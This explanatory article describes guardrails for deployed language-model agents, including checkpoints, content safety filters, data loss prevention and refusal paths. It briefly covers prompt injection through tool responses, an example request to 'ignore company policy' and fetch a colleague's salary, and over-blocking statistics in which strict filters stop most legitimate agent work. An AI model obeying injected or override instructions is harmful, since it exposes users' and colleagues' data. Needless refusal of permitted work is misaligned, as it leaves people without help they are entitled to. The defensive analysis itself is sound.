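# Guardrails for deployed language-model agents: content safety, data loss prevention and defined refusal paths

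## What guardrails are and where they act on an agent

A guardrail is a check, separate from a language model's training, that inspects an agent's inputs, actions or outputs and can change what happens next. An agent is a language model that can call tools (a document search, a database, an email account) in a loop to carry out a request. A plain chatbot can do harm only through what it writes, but an agent can also open a file that the person asking has no right to see, or send a message that can't be recalled, so an organisation that deploys one has to monitor its actions as well as its text.

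Two kinds of guardrail handle most detection. Content safety filters check for harmful material such as hate, violence or self-harm. Data loss prevention (DLP) checks for information that must not reach a given place or person, such as one employee's bank details in an email to another. Deployers also have to decide what happens when the agent should not answer, and they can do this in advance by defining a refusal path. Cloud providers sell much of this ready-made. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and Microsoft includes guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building and running agents.

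### One turn of an agent

A fictional company gives its staff a benefits assistant. The assistant answers questions from the company's policy documents, can read personnel records and can send email. One employee types: "How much parental leave do I have left, and can you send the dates to my manager?" The turn then runs roughly like this:

1. The application passes the message to the model, along with the company's standing instructions (the system prompt).
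2. The model calls the document search, which returns a few passages of the leave policy.
3. The model calls the personnel database for the employee's record, to find out how much leave she has already taken.
4. The record comes back, and the model works out the remainder.
5. The model drafts an email and calls the email tool with an address, a subject line and a text.
6. The email tool confirms that the message has gone, and the model writes its reply to the employee.

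The model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, so the model never touches the database or the mail server itself. A guardrail can therefore stop an action after the model writes the call and before the software runs it. An agent may repeat this cycle many times. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes dozens of steps for a single request, each with a different risk.

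Microsoft marks four places on the loop where a guardrail can inspect traffic. It calls them intervention points; the plainer word is checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What a guardrail can inspect | In the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The message, before the model reads it | The question about leave |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs | Whose record the model wants; the address and text of the email |
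| Tool response | What the tool returns, before the model reads it | Policy passages; the whole personnel record, salary included |
| Final output | The reply, before the user reads it | The leave balance |

Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* illustrates the same four points with an HR agent that a user tells to ignore company policy and fetch a colleague's salary. A guardrail could catch the wording of the request, the proposed database call, the salary figure the database returns, or the figure in the reply. These four checks are far from equally effective. An input check can easily flag "ignore company policy", but it would find nothing suspicious in a polite "What does Priya earn?" At the tool call, a guardrail can decide whether to allow the request by comparing the employee number in the arguments with that of the logged-in user, which requires no judgement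 about language.

The position of a check also limits what it can prevent. A filter on the benefits assistant's final reply doesn't check the email to the manager, which the assistant has already sent by then. Tool responses need inspection too, because documents, emails and web pages can contain hidden instructions that divert a model from its task, an attack called prompt injection. Microsoft scans both tool responses and user input for these instructions.

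The choice of four points is a convention. Microsoft has also published the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for checks on agents, which has eight: the four above, one before and one after each call to the model, one when the agent starts and one when it shuts down. More points give finer control but add delay, which Microsoft puts at about 50 to 100 milliseconds per checkpoint. Under the four-point scheme, the leave question, with its three tool calls, requires eight inspections, which take about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds if they run one after another.

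Knowing that an agent has a guardrail is therefore of little use to an administrator unless she also knows where it acts. In Foundry, the tool call and tool response checkpoints are still in preview, and an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. A deployer who sets a violence filter only on the agent's input and output leaves all tool calls and tool responses unscanned for violence. Hosted agents, which run from a software container that the customer supplies, have even less protection by default. They run without a content safety guardrail unless someone attaches one, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*.

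### Trained refusals and access permissions

Guardrails are separate from the refusals that developers train into a model, though people often confuse the two. Developers use human ratings, or a written list of principles, to teach a model to decline certain requests. The deploying company can neither read nor edit the tendency this creates inside the model. The training also covers only what the developer thought of, and no developer trained a model on the benefits assistant's rule that managers may see leave dates but not the reasons for the leave. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes an external check on agents' tool use and treats it as complementary to trained refusals, because the check requires no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes.

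*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives some measure of how many such mistakes remain. It uses policies written in Lean 4, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and compares every proposed tool call with the policy before the call runs. It was tested with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the check, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids; with it, they executed none. The zero is almost guaranteed, because the same policy defined the violations and blocked them. The 33 is more informative, but it comes from fairly small models (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), so it may overstate the problem for the largest ones.

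Instructions in the system prompt, such as "never disclose salaries", are not guardrails either. When Microsoft presented the Agent Control Specification, it called them useful but unenforceable, because they reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's words and the retrieved documents. The model usually follows them, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

Access permissions enforce limits on which files an account may open and which systems it may call, and they give a kind of assurance that no detector can. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka of the vendor Concentric AI argues that guardrails reduce the rate of bad outcomes but never to zero, whereas an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. Concentric AI has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument does not depend on it.

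Permissions alone can't protect data that the agent needs to do its job. The benefits assistant has to read personnel records. If it does so with the rights of the employee who is asking, it can open only her own record, and the question about Priya's salary fails without any guardrail. But if her record gives a medical reason for an earlier absence, the assistant could copy that reason into the email to her manager, sending it to the wrong person without violating any permission. Microsoft gives a similar example with a credential for Slack, the workplace chat service. Using the credential to post a meeting summary is harmless, but it becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Access control determines only whether a credential may call a resource, so a guardrail has to check whether the call is still safe after everything the agent has read.

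### Detector, rule and action

Every guardrail has three parts: a detector that labels or scores content, a rule that turns the label or score into a decision, and an action that carries out the decision. Suppose a detector gives a draft email a score of 0.92 for containing a bank account number. The company's rule might block any email to an outside address when that score exceeds 0.8, but allow the account number in a reply to the employee who owns the account. The detector's score is the same in both cases. A complaint that "the filter is wrong" may therefore be due to a bad rule, in which case retraining the detector would not help.

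Some vendors now sell the detector separately. The interface described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* only returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. The customer's software sets the threshold and the response, and can request a check before a tool runs or after it returns. Microsoft reports detection and filtering separately for several risks, in fields named "detected" and "filtered". A Foundry control on a model can annotate what it detects without blocking it, but the only option for an agent is to annotate and block.

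Detectors can use fixed rules, trained classifiers or a language model's judgement. According to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, the engine beneath Foundry's guardrails uses all three. Fixed rules suit tool calls well. In one example from the Agent Control Specification, an email agent must not write to outsiders. The policy checks the recipient's address and denies the call if the address is external, without using a model.

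Detectors built for conversation do worse on actions. *AgentTrust* gives the example of "rm -rf /", a command that irreversibly deletes everything on a computer. It notes that the verdict from Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, depends on the words around the command and not on its irreversibility. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends checking, before an action is executed, whether the agent has authority to use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources, and whether the action breaks a policy.

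The available actions, with the benefits assistant as the example, are these:

- Allow: the reply with the leave balance goes out unchanged.
- Mask: a placeholder replaces the account number, and the rest of the text goes out.
- Block: the email does not leave.
- Ask: the assistant shows the employee the draft and waits for her to confirm it.
- Hand over: the conversation, with its context, goes to a person in the benefits team.
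- Log: the system records what the detector found and what followed, usually alongside one of the other actions.

Vendors support different subsets of guardrails. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* lets developers set conditions on each tool for bringing in a human. Logs also need protection. AWS notes that content its guardrails block still appears as plain text in the model invocation logs if the customer has turned on logging. An account number that a guardrail keeps out of an email can therefore still end up in a log file.

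When a guardrail blocks something, the system also needs a defined next step. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a standard sequence in which the guardrail checks the user's input first. If it intervenes, the system discards the model's output and sends the user a preset message. If the input passes, the guardrail checks the model's response. The user then receives the response unchanged, the response with sensitive parts masked, or another preset message in its place.

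A blocked tool call is different because the guardrail's response can go back to the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. After receiving feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set limit. Sankar and colleagues compared this kind of feedback with a bare denial and found that it cut the number of repeated blocked calls and raised task success for four of their five models. This result concerns software recovering from a refusal, and whether people benefit in the same way depends on what a refusal path contains.

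### What a commercial guardrail contains

AWS's *Create your guardrail* is a fair inventory of what a customer can buy:

- Content filters detect harmful text or images in set categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct) and also attempts to manipulate the model.
- Denied topics are subjects that the deployer describes in words and forbids, such as illegal investment advice at a bank.
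- Word filters block exact words or phrases, for example profanity or a competitor's name.
- Sensitive information filters find personal data, or patterns that the customer defines, and block or mask them.
- Contextual grounding checks test whether an answer has support in the source documents and whether it addresses the question.
- Automated reasoning checks compare an answer with logical rules that the deployer has written, such as a rule that a shop's chatbot may recommend only products in stock.

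Microsoft instead builds a guardrail from controls, each of which specifies a risk, one or more checkpoints and an action. Its list of risks overlaps heavily with Amazon's, but its groundedness check works only on models, not yet on agents. Microsoft also has a task adherence control, meant to catch actions that stray from what the user asked for. Customer-written rules were still in private preview in November, according to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026).

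A deployer can also let Foundry propose the controls. Microsoft describes a short questionnaire about who uses the agent, what data it handles and what it can do. For the benefits assistant, answering "internal teams" leads to lighter controls, handling personal data adds personal data detection, and being able to send email adds task adherence and action validation. Lighter controls for internal users are sensible for abusive language but poorly suited to protecting salary data, because colleagues are the people most likely to ask for it.

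### False blocks and misses

A guardrail can go wrong in two ways, and each has a name.

| | Policy allows the content | Policy forbids the content |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail lets it through | Correct pass | Miss |
| Guardrail stops it | False block | Correct block |

A false block occurs when a guardrail stops a legitimate request, such as when a self-harm filter stops an employee from asking the benefits assistant what the health plan covers after a suicide attempt. A miss occurs when a guardrail lets through something it should have stopped, such as an email in which the assistant tells a manager an employee's diagnosis in everyday words that match none of the guardrail's patterns.

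The false-block rate is the share of acceptable items that a guardrail stops, and the miss rate is the share of forbidden items that it lets through. Because the two rates have different denominators, a guardrail can score well on both and still stop more acceptable items than forbidden ones. In a hypothetical month of 10,000 messages, 50 ask for something forbidden. A guardrail with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% would stop 45 of those 50, but it would also stop about 100 of the 9,950 acceptable messages, so more than two-thirds of the messages it stopped would be acceptable.

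Raising the rule's threshold reduces false blocks but causes more misses. Only a better detector reduces both. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing, so a company's error rates can change even when nobody there has changed a setting. Which error to tolerate depends on the checkpoint. If the assistant wrongly withholds a reply about dental cover, the employee can ask a colleague, but the company can't retrieve an email that has reached the wrong inbox.

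## Content safety filters

Microsoft turns on a content safety filter by default for nearly all models in Foundry, so a company can be using filter settings that nobody there chose.

### One message through a filter

An employee writes to the benefits assistant that a friend took his own life last month and that she has had thoughts of harming herself since. She asks what counselling the health plan covers. With Microsoft's filter in place, her message takes this route:

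1. The application sends the message to a classifier before the model reads it. Microsoft trained the classifier, a neural network, on four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
2. The classifier gives the message a score from 0 to 7 in each category. A text can score in several categories at once. Microsoft lists a very similar message as an example of a 3 for self-harm.
3. The filter converts the score into one of four severity levels: safe, low, medium or high. A 3 counts as low.
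4. The rule compares that level with the company's threshold for self-harm. The default threshold is medium, so the message passes.
5. The model reads the message and writes a reply, which goes through the same steps before the employee sees it.

If the company had set the threshold to low, the message would have stopped at step 4. According to Microsoft, the service would then have returned an error describing the rule the message had triggered. The application would have had to turn that error into a message a distressed employee could understand.

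The score measures the severity of the content, not the probability that the classifier is correct. A score of 3 out of 7 means that the message is fairly mild, if the classification is correct. Moving the threshold therefore changes both what the company allows people to write and which of the classifier's mistakes have consequences.

### Severity levels and thresholds

The self-harm category shows what each level contains and which settings block it.

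| Level | Score | Self-harm content at this level | Thresholds that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0–1 | Statistics, medical information, first-aid tips | None |
| Low | 2–3 | Suicide in fiction; a person's own experience, including a search for professional help | Low |
| Medium | 4–5 | Mockery of survivors; wishes or fantasies about suicide; requests for ways to self-harm | Low, medium |
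| High | 6–7 | Instructions for suicide, or praise of it | Low, medium, high |

Each threshold takes its name from the mildest content it blocks, so "low" is the strictest setting. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* correctly describes the setting that blocks low, medium and high content as the strictest, but two other Microsoft pages label the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". Microsoft's troubleshooting advice also lists a high setting as a possible cause of false blocks. An administrator who trusted those labels and chose "high" for stricter filtering would block only the most severe content.

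The levels also overlap more than the table suggests. Microsoft puts personal experiences of self-harm under both low and medium. If the employee had added that she sometimes wishes she were dead, the default filter could have blocked her request for counselling. In the violence category, history and education count as safe contexts, yet a historical reference to genocide counts as medium even when the writer doesn't endorse it. Because the definitions don't settle such cases, a company has to run its own typical messages through the filter to see which levels it assigns.

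Suppose the company wants to block only medium and high content. The classifier will sometimes grade a medium message as low, and a filter with its threshold at medium will let that message through. Setting the threshold to low catches these messages, but it also blocks every message that really is low, including the question about counselling.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) measured this trade-off on agent tasks. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, scored the risk of 352 tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, half of them harmful and half benign. Ray then set the blocking threshold to target three different miss rates and averaged the results over repeated splits of the data.

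| Target miss rate | Observed misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 44% |

Each step towards fewer misses raised the false-block rate by more than the one before. The last ten-point drop in the miss rate added 28 points to the false-block rate, because the remaining harmful tasks had scores in the same range as many benign ones.

### Trained classifiers, written policies and word lists

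Microsoft's filter and Llama Guard both use the most common design, a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms. Llama Guard, which anyone can download, is a language model that Meta trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". It responds quickly because the answer is only a few tokens long. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, measured 29 milliseconds per item for Llama Guard 3. But a deployer who uses only this answer gets no score, and so has no threshold to adjust.

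Some newer classifiers write out their reasoning before they decide. GuardReasoner, for example, produces about 270 tokens of reasoning per item and takes 792 milliseconds in its largest version. Liu and colleagues trained a successor, RealGuard, that does the intermediate steps in the network's internal states instead of in words. It takes 57 milliseconds and can produce a written explanation afterwards if an auditor wants one.

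A classifier detects only the categories of harm it was trained to find, and these differ between providers. AWS has a category for misconduct, which Microsoft lacks, but none for self-harm, which Microsoft covers. A company that moved the benefits assistant from one provider to the other would gain one kind of protection and lose another, even if its own policy stayed the same.

The alternative is a model that reads the deployer's policy along with each message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. The benefits team could write a policy such as:

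- Allow questions about cover for self-harm, suicide attempts and counselling.
- Block requests for methods of self-harm.
- Flag any statement that the writer intends to harm herself now.

A written policy separates a question about insurance from a cry for help, which a severity scale can't do because it may rate both "low" or "medium". The team can also change the policy by editing a paragraph, without retraining. But the team has to do work that a vendor otherwise does. It has to write definitions that hold up in unforeseen cases and retest after each edit, because a small change in wording can change many verdicts.

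Ray's experiments offer some indirect evidence of how well such models do. Ray gave 23 models, ranging from half a billion parameters to commercial frontier systems, the same short prompt, which asked them to rate how likely an action was to violate a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial policy. The test used 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to find. Depending on the model, a random violation was rated above a random acceptable item 66% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not reliably better, though a test with only 132 items could have missed moderate differences. The prompt was far vaguer than the policy above, so a well-written policy might do better.

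Word lists, such as the AWS word filter, are much simpler, and anyone can read one and predict what it will do. Microsoft lets a deployer attach several lists to the prompt, the reply or both. A list suits terms that are unacceptable in any context, such as a slur or the code name of a secret project.

Blocklists fail when harm depends on meaning rather than specific words. Microsoft gives a score of 0 to a sentence telling a colleague not to keep "killing yourself over this project". A blocklist containing "killing yourself" would block that sentence but allow "I can't see a reason to carry on". A classifier might handle both correctly.

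### Measured accuracy

Researchers usually report a filter's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Recall, R, is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. Precision, P, is the share of its blocks that are correct. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

usually written as a percentage, so that 100 means no errors of either kind.

Newer filters are not always more accurate. On a set of nine public benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 scored 68.8 on users' requests and its successor, Llama Guard 4, scored 65.5. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did better, but its scores depended on strictness. It has a middle grade for debatable content, which a deployer can count as harmful under a strict setting or safe under a loose one. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.7 on requests with the loose setting and 76.5 with the strict one. On models' responses, the strict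 setting scored higher, at 81.3 against 79.1. Using the same setting for requests and responses is therefore unlikely to be the best choice.

RealGuard scores 82.8 on requests and 81.6 on responses, close to Qwen3Guard. Its developers reported these scores, and the margins over the best rivals are small.

All these benchmarks consist mostly of everyday language, whereas *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on professional language. Its example is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request is for help hiding risk. A filter without that knowledge would not recognize the request as harmful.

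To build the test, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. They derived harmless prompts from the Wikipedia articles. Three language models from different companies then labelled every item, and the researchers kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. The final test has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. For comparison, the last column below gives each filter's average on six public prompt benchmarks.

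| Filter | Specialist prompts (F1) | Specialist responses (F1) | Public prompts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | 14.1 | 2.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 |

Azure's very poor result of 14.1 is probably due in large part to its category list. Choi and colleagues count fraud, privacy violations and unqualified professional advice among their 13 harms, and Azure's four categories include none of these. A deployer in finance should read the result as a sign that the standard filter doesn't cover financial wrongdoing, not that it misreads violence or hate.

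ExpGuard's lead also needs some discounting because Choi and colleagues trained it on data from the same pipeline that produced the test. When they retrained it without the specialist data, its score on prompts fell to 85.3, about level with WildGuard. Its score on responses barely moved, to 92.0, so its advantage there has some other source. Bankers among the authors checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the language models, but no doctor or lawyer checked the rest.

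Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the collection from which the test is drawn labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful. Arbitrage betting means placing opposite bets with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit, and according to the accompanying explanation, it isn't always illegal. A high score on such items shows agreement with one view of what is harmful, which a particular bank may not share.

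Content filters can also fail when they have to judge an agent's actions. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, where it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable calls. On the instructions from AgentDojo, it flagged only 19 of the 35 planted instructions (54%) and 10% of the 97 legitimate user tasks. Ray's explanation is that a list of content harms only partly covers violations by agents. For example, an instruction to pay an invoice into a new account contains no hate, violence or sexual content, even if an attacker wrote it.

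The 54% is partly a result of the test's design. Llama Guard received each instruction without the conversation around it. The same instruction can be legitimate when it comes from the user and an attack when it arrives inside an email, and no filter could distinguish the two from the words alone.

Another of Ray's experiments supports this, though it also shows that knowing an instruction's source helps only if the model can use that information. The experiment used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters, shown where the instruction came from, rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 and gave equal ratings in the other 108.

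Language coverage is also limited. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in other languages, which include Korean. Choi and colleagues, who work at a Korean university and a Korean bank, tested ExpGuard only in English.

A company whose employees write in Korean or Polish needs its own measurements of the filter's error rates in that language. False blocks are easier to measure than misses because acceptable messages are plentiful, whereas someone has to collect or write the harmful ones. If the filter blocks none of 300 randomly chosen acceptable messages in Polish, the company can be about 95% confident that the false-block rate for such messages is under 1%.

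### Why most blocks can be wrong

In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 50 of them forbidden, more than two-thirds of the blocked messages were acceptable. Harmful messages are probably rarer than that in a benefits assistant's traffic, so an even smaller share of its blocks would be correct.

Suppose a detector with the same error rates (10% misses, 1% false blocks) handles 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

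- Harmful messages stopped: 90% of 100 = 90.
- Acceptable messages stopped: 1% of 99,900 = 999.
- Share of blocks that are correct: 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

Eleven out of twelve people who see a block have done nothing wrong. Catching more harmful messages would barely improve this, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 9% of its blocks would be correct. The false-block rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% before half the blocks were correct.

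The same arithmetic limits how useful an F1 score is to a deployer, because the score depends on the mix of harmful and acceptable messages. This detector would score 94 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but it scores 15 on the 100,000 messages.

Ray measured worse rates for Llama Guard 3 than those in the example. If its 9% false-block rate on tool calls applied to the example's messages, it would block about 9,000 acceptable messages while catching 85 harmful ones.

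A low share of correct blocks matters less if the first detector only selects messages for further checking. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured, GuardReasoner would need about 22 hours to process all 100,000 messages, but about 14 minutes for the 1,089 that the first detector stopped.

### Over-blocking in a running agent

A false block can affect more than a single reply when an agent is working, because everything that depends on the blocked tool call can fail. Ray measured this by running a small agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, through 949 AgentDojo episodes. Each episode combined an ordinary task with a planted instruction. A second model rated every tool call before it ran and blocked those rated above a threshold.

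| | No check | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict check stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. This blocking was most clearly wasteful in the 560 episodes set in an office workspace with email and documents, where no attack succeeded even without a check. The strict check still blocked 85% of calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient check interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

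The models were small, and the agent finished only a quarter of its tasks to begin with, so the exact figures won't carry over to a current commercial agent. The two checks also used different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, the strict check prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when the check was present. Ray attributes these 5 to blocked agents taking a different route, which can lead them into another attack. This effect is likely to matter for stronger agents too. Because of it, a deployer can't fully predict how an agent will behave with a filter from logs recorded without one, and has to test the agent with the filter on.

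### Relaxing the filter for some staff

A filter classifies content without regard to the reader's purpose. This works well enough for most staff, because few people in a benefits office have a reason to handle threats or abuse. But some staff have to work with harmful material. An investigator handling a harassment complaint may want an assistant to summarise forty threatening messages, and the filter will flag all of them.

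Raising the threshold often doesn't stop a filter from blocking legitimate work. A police analyst needs to work with messages such as a threat to blow up a hospital, but Microsoft grades that threat as high severity, so every setting except "off" would block it.

Microsoft has added a switch for such cases to Copilot, its workplace assistant, and to its agents. It gives content moderation, investigations, law enforcement and legal review as examples of work that might require it. The switch turns off the filtering of sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, within these limits:

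- It appears only for people whose administrator has enabled it.
- It applies to one conversation, and every new conversation starts with the filter on.
- Once off, the filter stays off until that conversation ends.
- Defences against prompt injection, copyright safeguards and image protections remain on.

Investigators have particular reason to keep the injection defence, because hostile people wrote much of what they read, and a threatening email could also contain instructions for the assistant. The exception for images is less convenient, because moderators often receive evidence as screenshots, which the switch does not cover.

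A company that builds its own agent on Foundry can arrange something similar. An application can override the normal filter configuration for a single request by naming a different one in that request. The benefits assistant could look up the employee's role and choose a looser configuration for the two people who handle harassment complaints. The company's server has to look up the role from the login, because a user could type any role into the chat.

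Any customer can set Microsoft's filter thresholds to low, medium or high, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a harm filter off or have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. A company without that status can let its investigators read medium-severity material through its own agent, but they would need Copilot's switch or a person to read the most severe material.

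## Data loss prevention

An email that lists forty employees' bank account numbers would pass a content safety filter, because bank details fall into none of its harm categories. Data loss prevention (DLP), which is older than language models, is meant to stop such emails. In the early 2000s, sensitive data could leave a company by only a few routes, such as email and USB drives, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* Today's DLP products have many more routes to cover but still use many of the same detection methods.

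### Patterns, checksums and nearby words

The simplest detector looks for a pattern. Most payment cards have a 16-digit number, so a rule can search for 16 digits, with or without spaces between the groups. Programmers write these patterns as regular expressions, a notation for describing strings of characters. Microsoft's data protection product, Purview, comes with more than 300 sensitive information types, each defining one kind of data. Most rely on patterns, according to Office365ITPros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025).

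A search for 16 digits also finds parcel numbers and order numbers. Card numbers have a built-in test that removes most of these, because the last digit is a check digit calculated from the others. The test is called the Luhn algorithm:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9 (a 6 becomes 12, then 3).
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled.
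4. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10.

For example, developers test payment software with the number 4111 1111 1111 1111. The doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + (7 × 2) = 22. The other eight digits are 1s and add 8, so the sum is 30 and the number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as a 2, the sum is 31 and the number fails.

The Luhn algorithm is designed to catch typing errors, and it can't confirm that a bank issued the number. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the algorithm's sum a multiple of 10, so one random number in ten passes. If an agent at a delivery company handles 5,000 random 16-digit parcel numbers a day, about 500 of them will look like valid card numbers.

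Rules therefore often also require a context word, such as "card", "Visa" or "expires", within a set distance of the number. This removes most of the parcel numbers, but it also misses a real card number that someone sends with no explanation. To handle this, a rule might block a number that passes the checksum if a context word is nearby, and only log it otherwise.

Context words matter even more for numbers without a checksum, such as nine-digit US Social Security numbers. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a US bank account number only as typically 10 to 12 digits long, which also fits a phone number with its area code. The page describes one type of US tax number more narrowly, as nine digits starting with 9 and with a 7 or 8 in fourth place, but one in fifty random nine-digit numbers still fits. The benefits assistant handles mostly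 bank account numbers and few card numbers, so pattern matching will work less well for it than for a shop.

### Names, addresses and other data without a pattern

DLP products use entity recognition to find names, addresses and ages, because no regular expression can list every name. A statistical model, trained on text with such items marked, labels words according to the words around them. For example, "Jordan" is probably a person in "Jordan is off sick" and a country in "our office in Jordan".

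The AWS filter uses a model of this kind alongside any patterns the customer adds. It classifies "John Doe Organization" as an organisation and "Jane Doe Street" as an address, rather than as people's names. It can also recognise a card number from the last four digits alone, which a checksum can't confirm.

But such a detector needs context. AWS advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases, because a string of digits could be a user ID or an encryption key depending on the text around it. A detector that finds the account number in "Please pay my salary into account 4002118765" may miss it when a database returns the ten digits alone.

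Customers can add patterns for identifiers that only they use, such as booking numbers. The AWS filter doesn't support lookaround in these patterns. Lookaround is a feature of regular expressions that checks the text before or after a match without including that text in the match. A company that wants to mask six-digit employee numbers only when they follow the words "Employee no." has to include those words in the pattern, so the filter masks them too.

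### Real records, fingerprints and labels

A company that already knows which data it wants to protect can search for those exact values, a method called exact data matching. For example, the company exports a table of its employees' account numbers, and the DLP software converts each one into a hash, a code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. When the software later finds a number of the right length in an email, it hashes that number and looks for the result in its table of hashes. Eight-digit account numbers have only 100 million possible values, so an attacker who stole the table could hash them all and compare. Good software prevents this by mixing a secret value into each hash.

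False matches are rare. With 5,000 employees and eight-digit account numbers, a random eight-digit number has a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching a real one. Requiring the surname from the same row to appear nearby reduces false matches further. The method misses anything that isn't in the table, such as the account number of someone who joined after the last export.

Document fingerprinting applies a similar idea to whole texts. The software splits a document into short overlapping runs of words, hashes them and keeps some of the hashes. A new text that shares enough of these hashes counts as a match. This works well for forms because a completed form still contains all the wording of the blank one. Office365ITPros describes creating a sensitive information type in Purview from samples of the W-8BEN, a US tax form for foreign individuals, but the new type could not be used in Purview's rules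 for Copilot.

DLP software can read a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", on a file or email and apply the rule for that label without interpreting the content. A person or program has already made that judgement when labelling the file, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the label's accuracy.

| Method | Suited to | A typical false block | A typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, checksum and context words | Card numbers, national insurance numbers | A parcel number near the word "card" | A number written out in words |
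| Entity recognition | Names, addresses, ages | A product named after a person | An unusual name in a very short message |
| Exact data matching | Account and employee numbers | A reference number that matches a real account | A new employee's account |
| Document fingerprint | Forms, contracts | A blank copy of the form | A summary of a contract |
| Sensitivity label | Whole files and emails | A lunch menu marked "Confidential" | A salary list that nobody labelled |

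Language models make the fingerprint's weakness much more serious because a model that summarises a paragraph writes new words, while an employee who copies it into an email keeps the original ones. A fingerprint of the original then matches little of the summary, and a pattern helps only if the model repeats a number. TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era* says that a confidential paragraph about a planned merger may trigger no rule, and that labelling every variation of such text is unrealistic.

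A label on a source file can prevent the model from rewriting or summarising the file's contents if a rule uses the label to block the file before the model reads it.

### What happens after a match

The AWS filter can block a message, mask the protected value or only report that it found one. Masking replaces the value with its type, so "Priya Shah" becomes "{NAME}". AWS suggests blocking for an assistant that answers general questions from public documents, and masking for one that summarises conversations between customers and service staff. The first task should not involve personal data, and the summaries remain useful without it.

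Masking can break an agent that needs the masked value. Suppose an employee asks the benefits assistant to pay her salary into a new account and types the account number. If the filter masks her message, the model receives a placeholder instead of the number, so it can't update the payroll system or, at worst, enters the placeholder there. AWS lets customers choose different actions for prompts and responses, so this company could let the number through in prompts and mask it only in responses.

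Purview offers two narrower actions for Copilot. One stops it from using a labelled file or email to generate an answer. The other stops it from searching the web but still lets it answer from the company's own data.

A data loss prevention rule that blocks only Copilot's web search, not the whole prompt, can still leave the user with a useful answer. For example, an employee might type her passport number and ask which visa she needs for a conference in Brazil and whether the company will pay for it. If the rule blocks the prompt, she gets no answer. If it blocks only the web search, her passport number doesn't go to an outside search provider, and Copilot can still find the company's travel policy and answer the question about payment. Blocking the whole prompt makes sense only if the company doesn't want Copilot to process passport numbers at all.

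### Tool calls and Amazon's filter

The AWS filter checks the user's messages and the model's replies. AWS states that the filter does not check for personal data in the arguments in a model's tool calls, the results that tools return, or the tool descriptions. In AWS's example, a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the filter doesn't mask the address.

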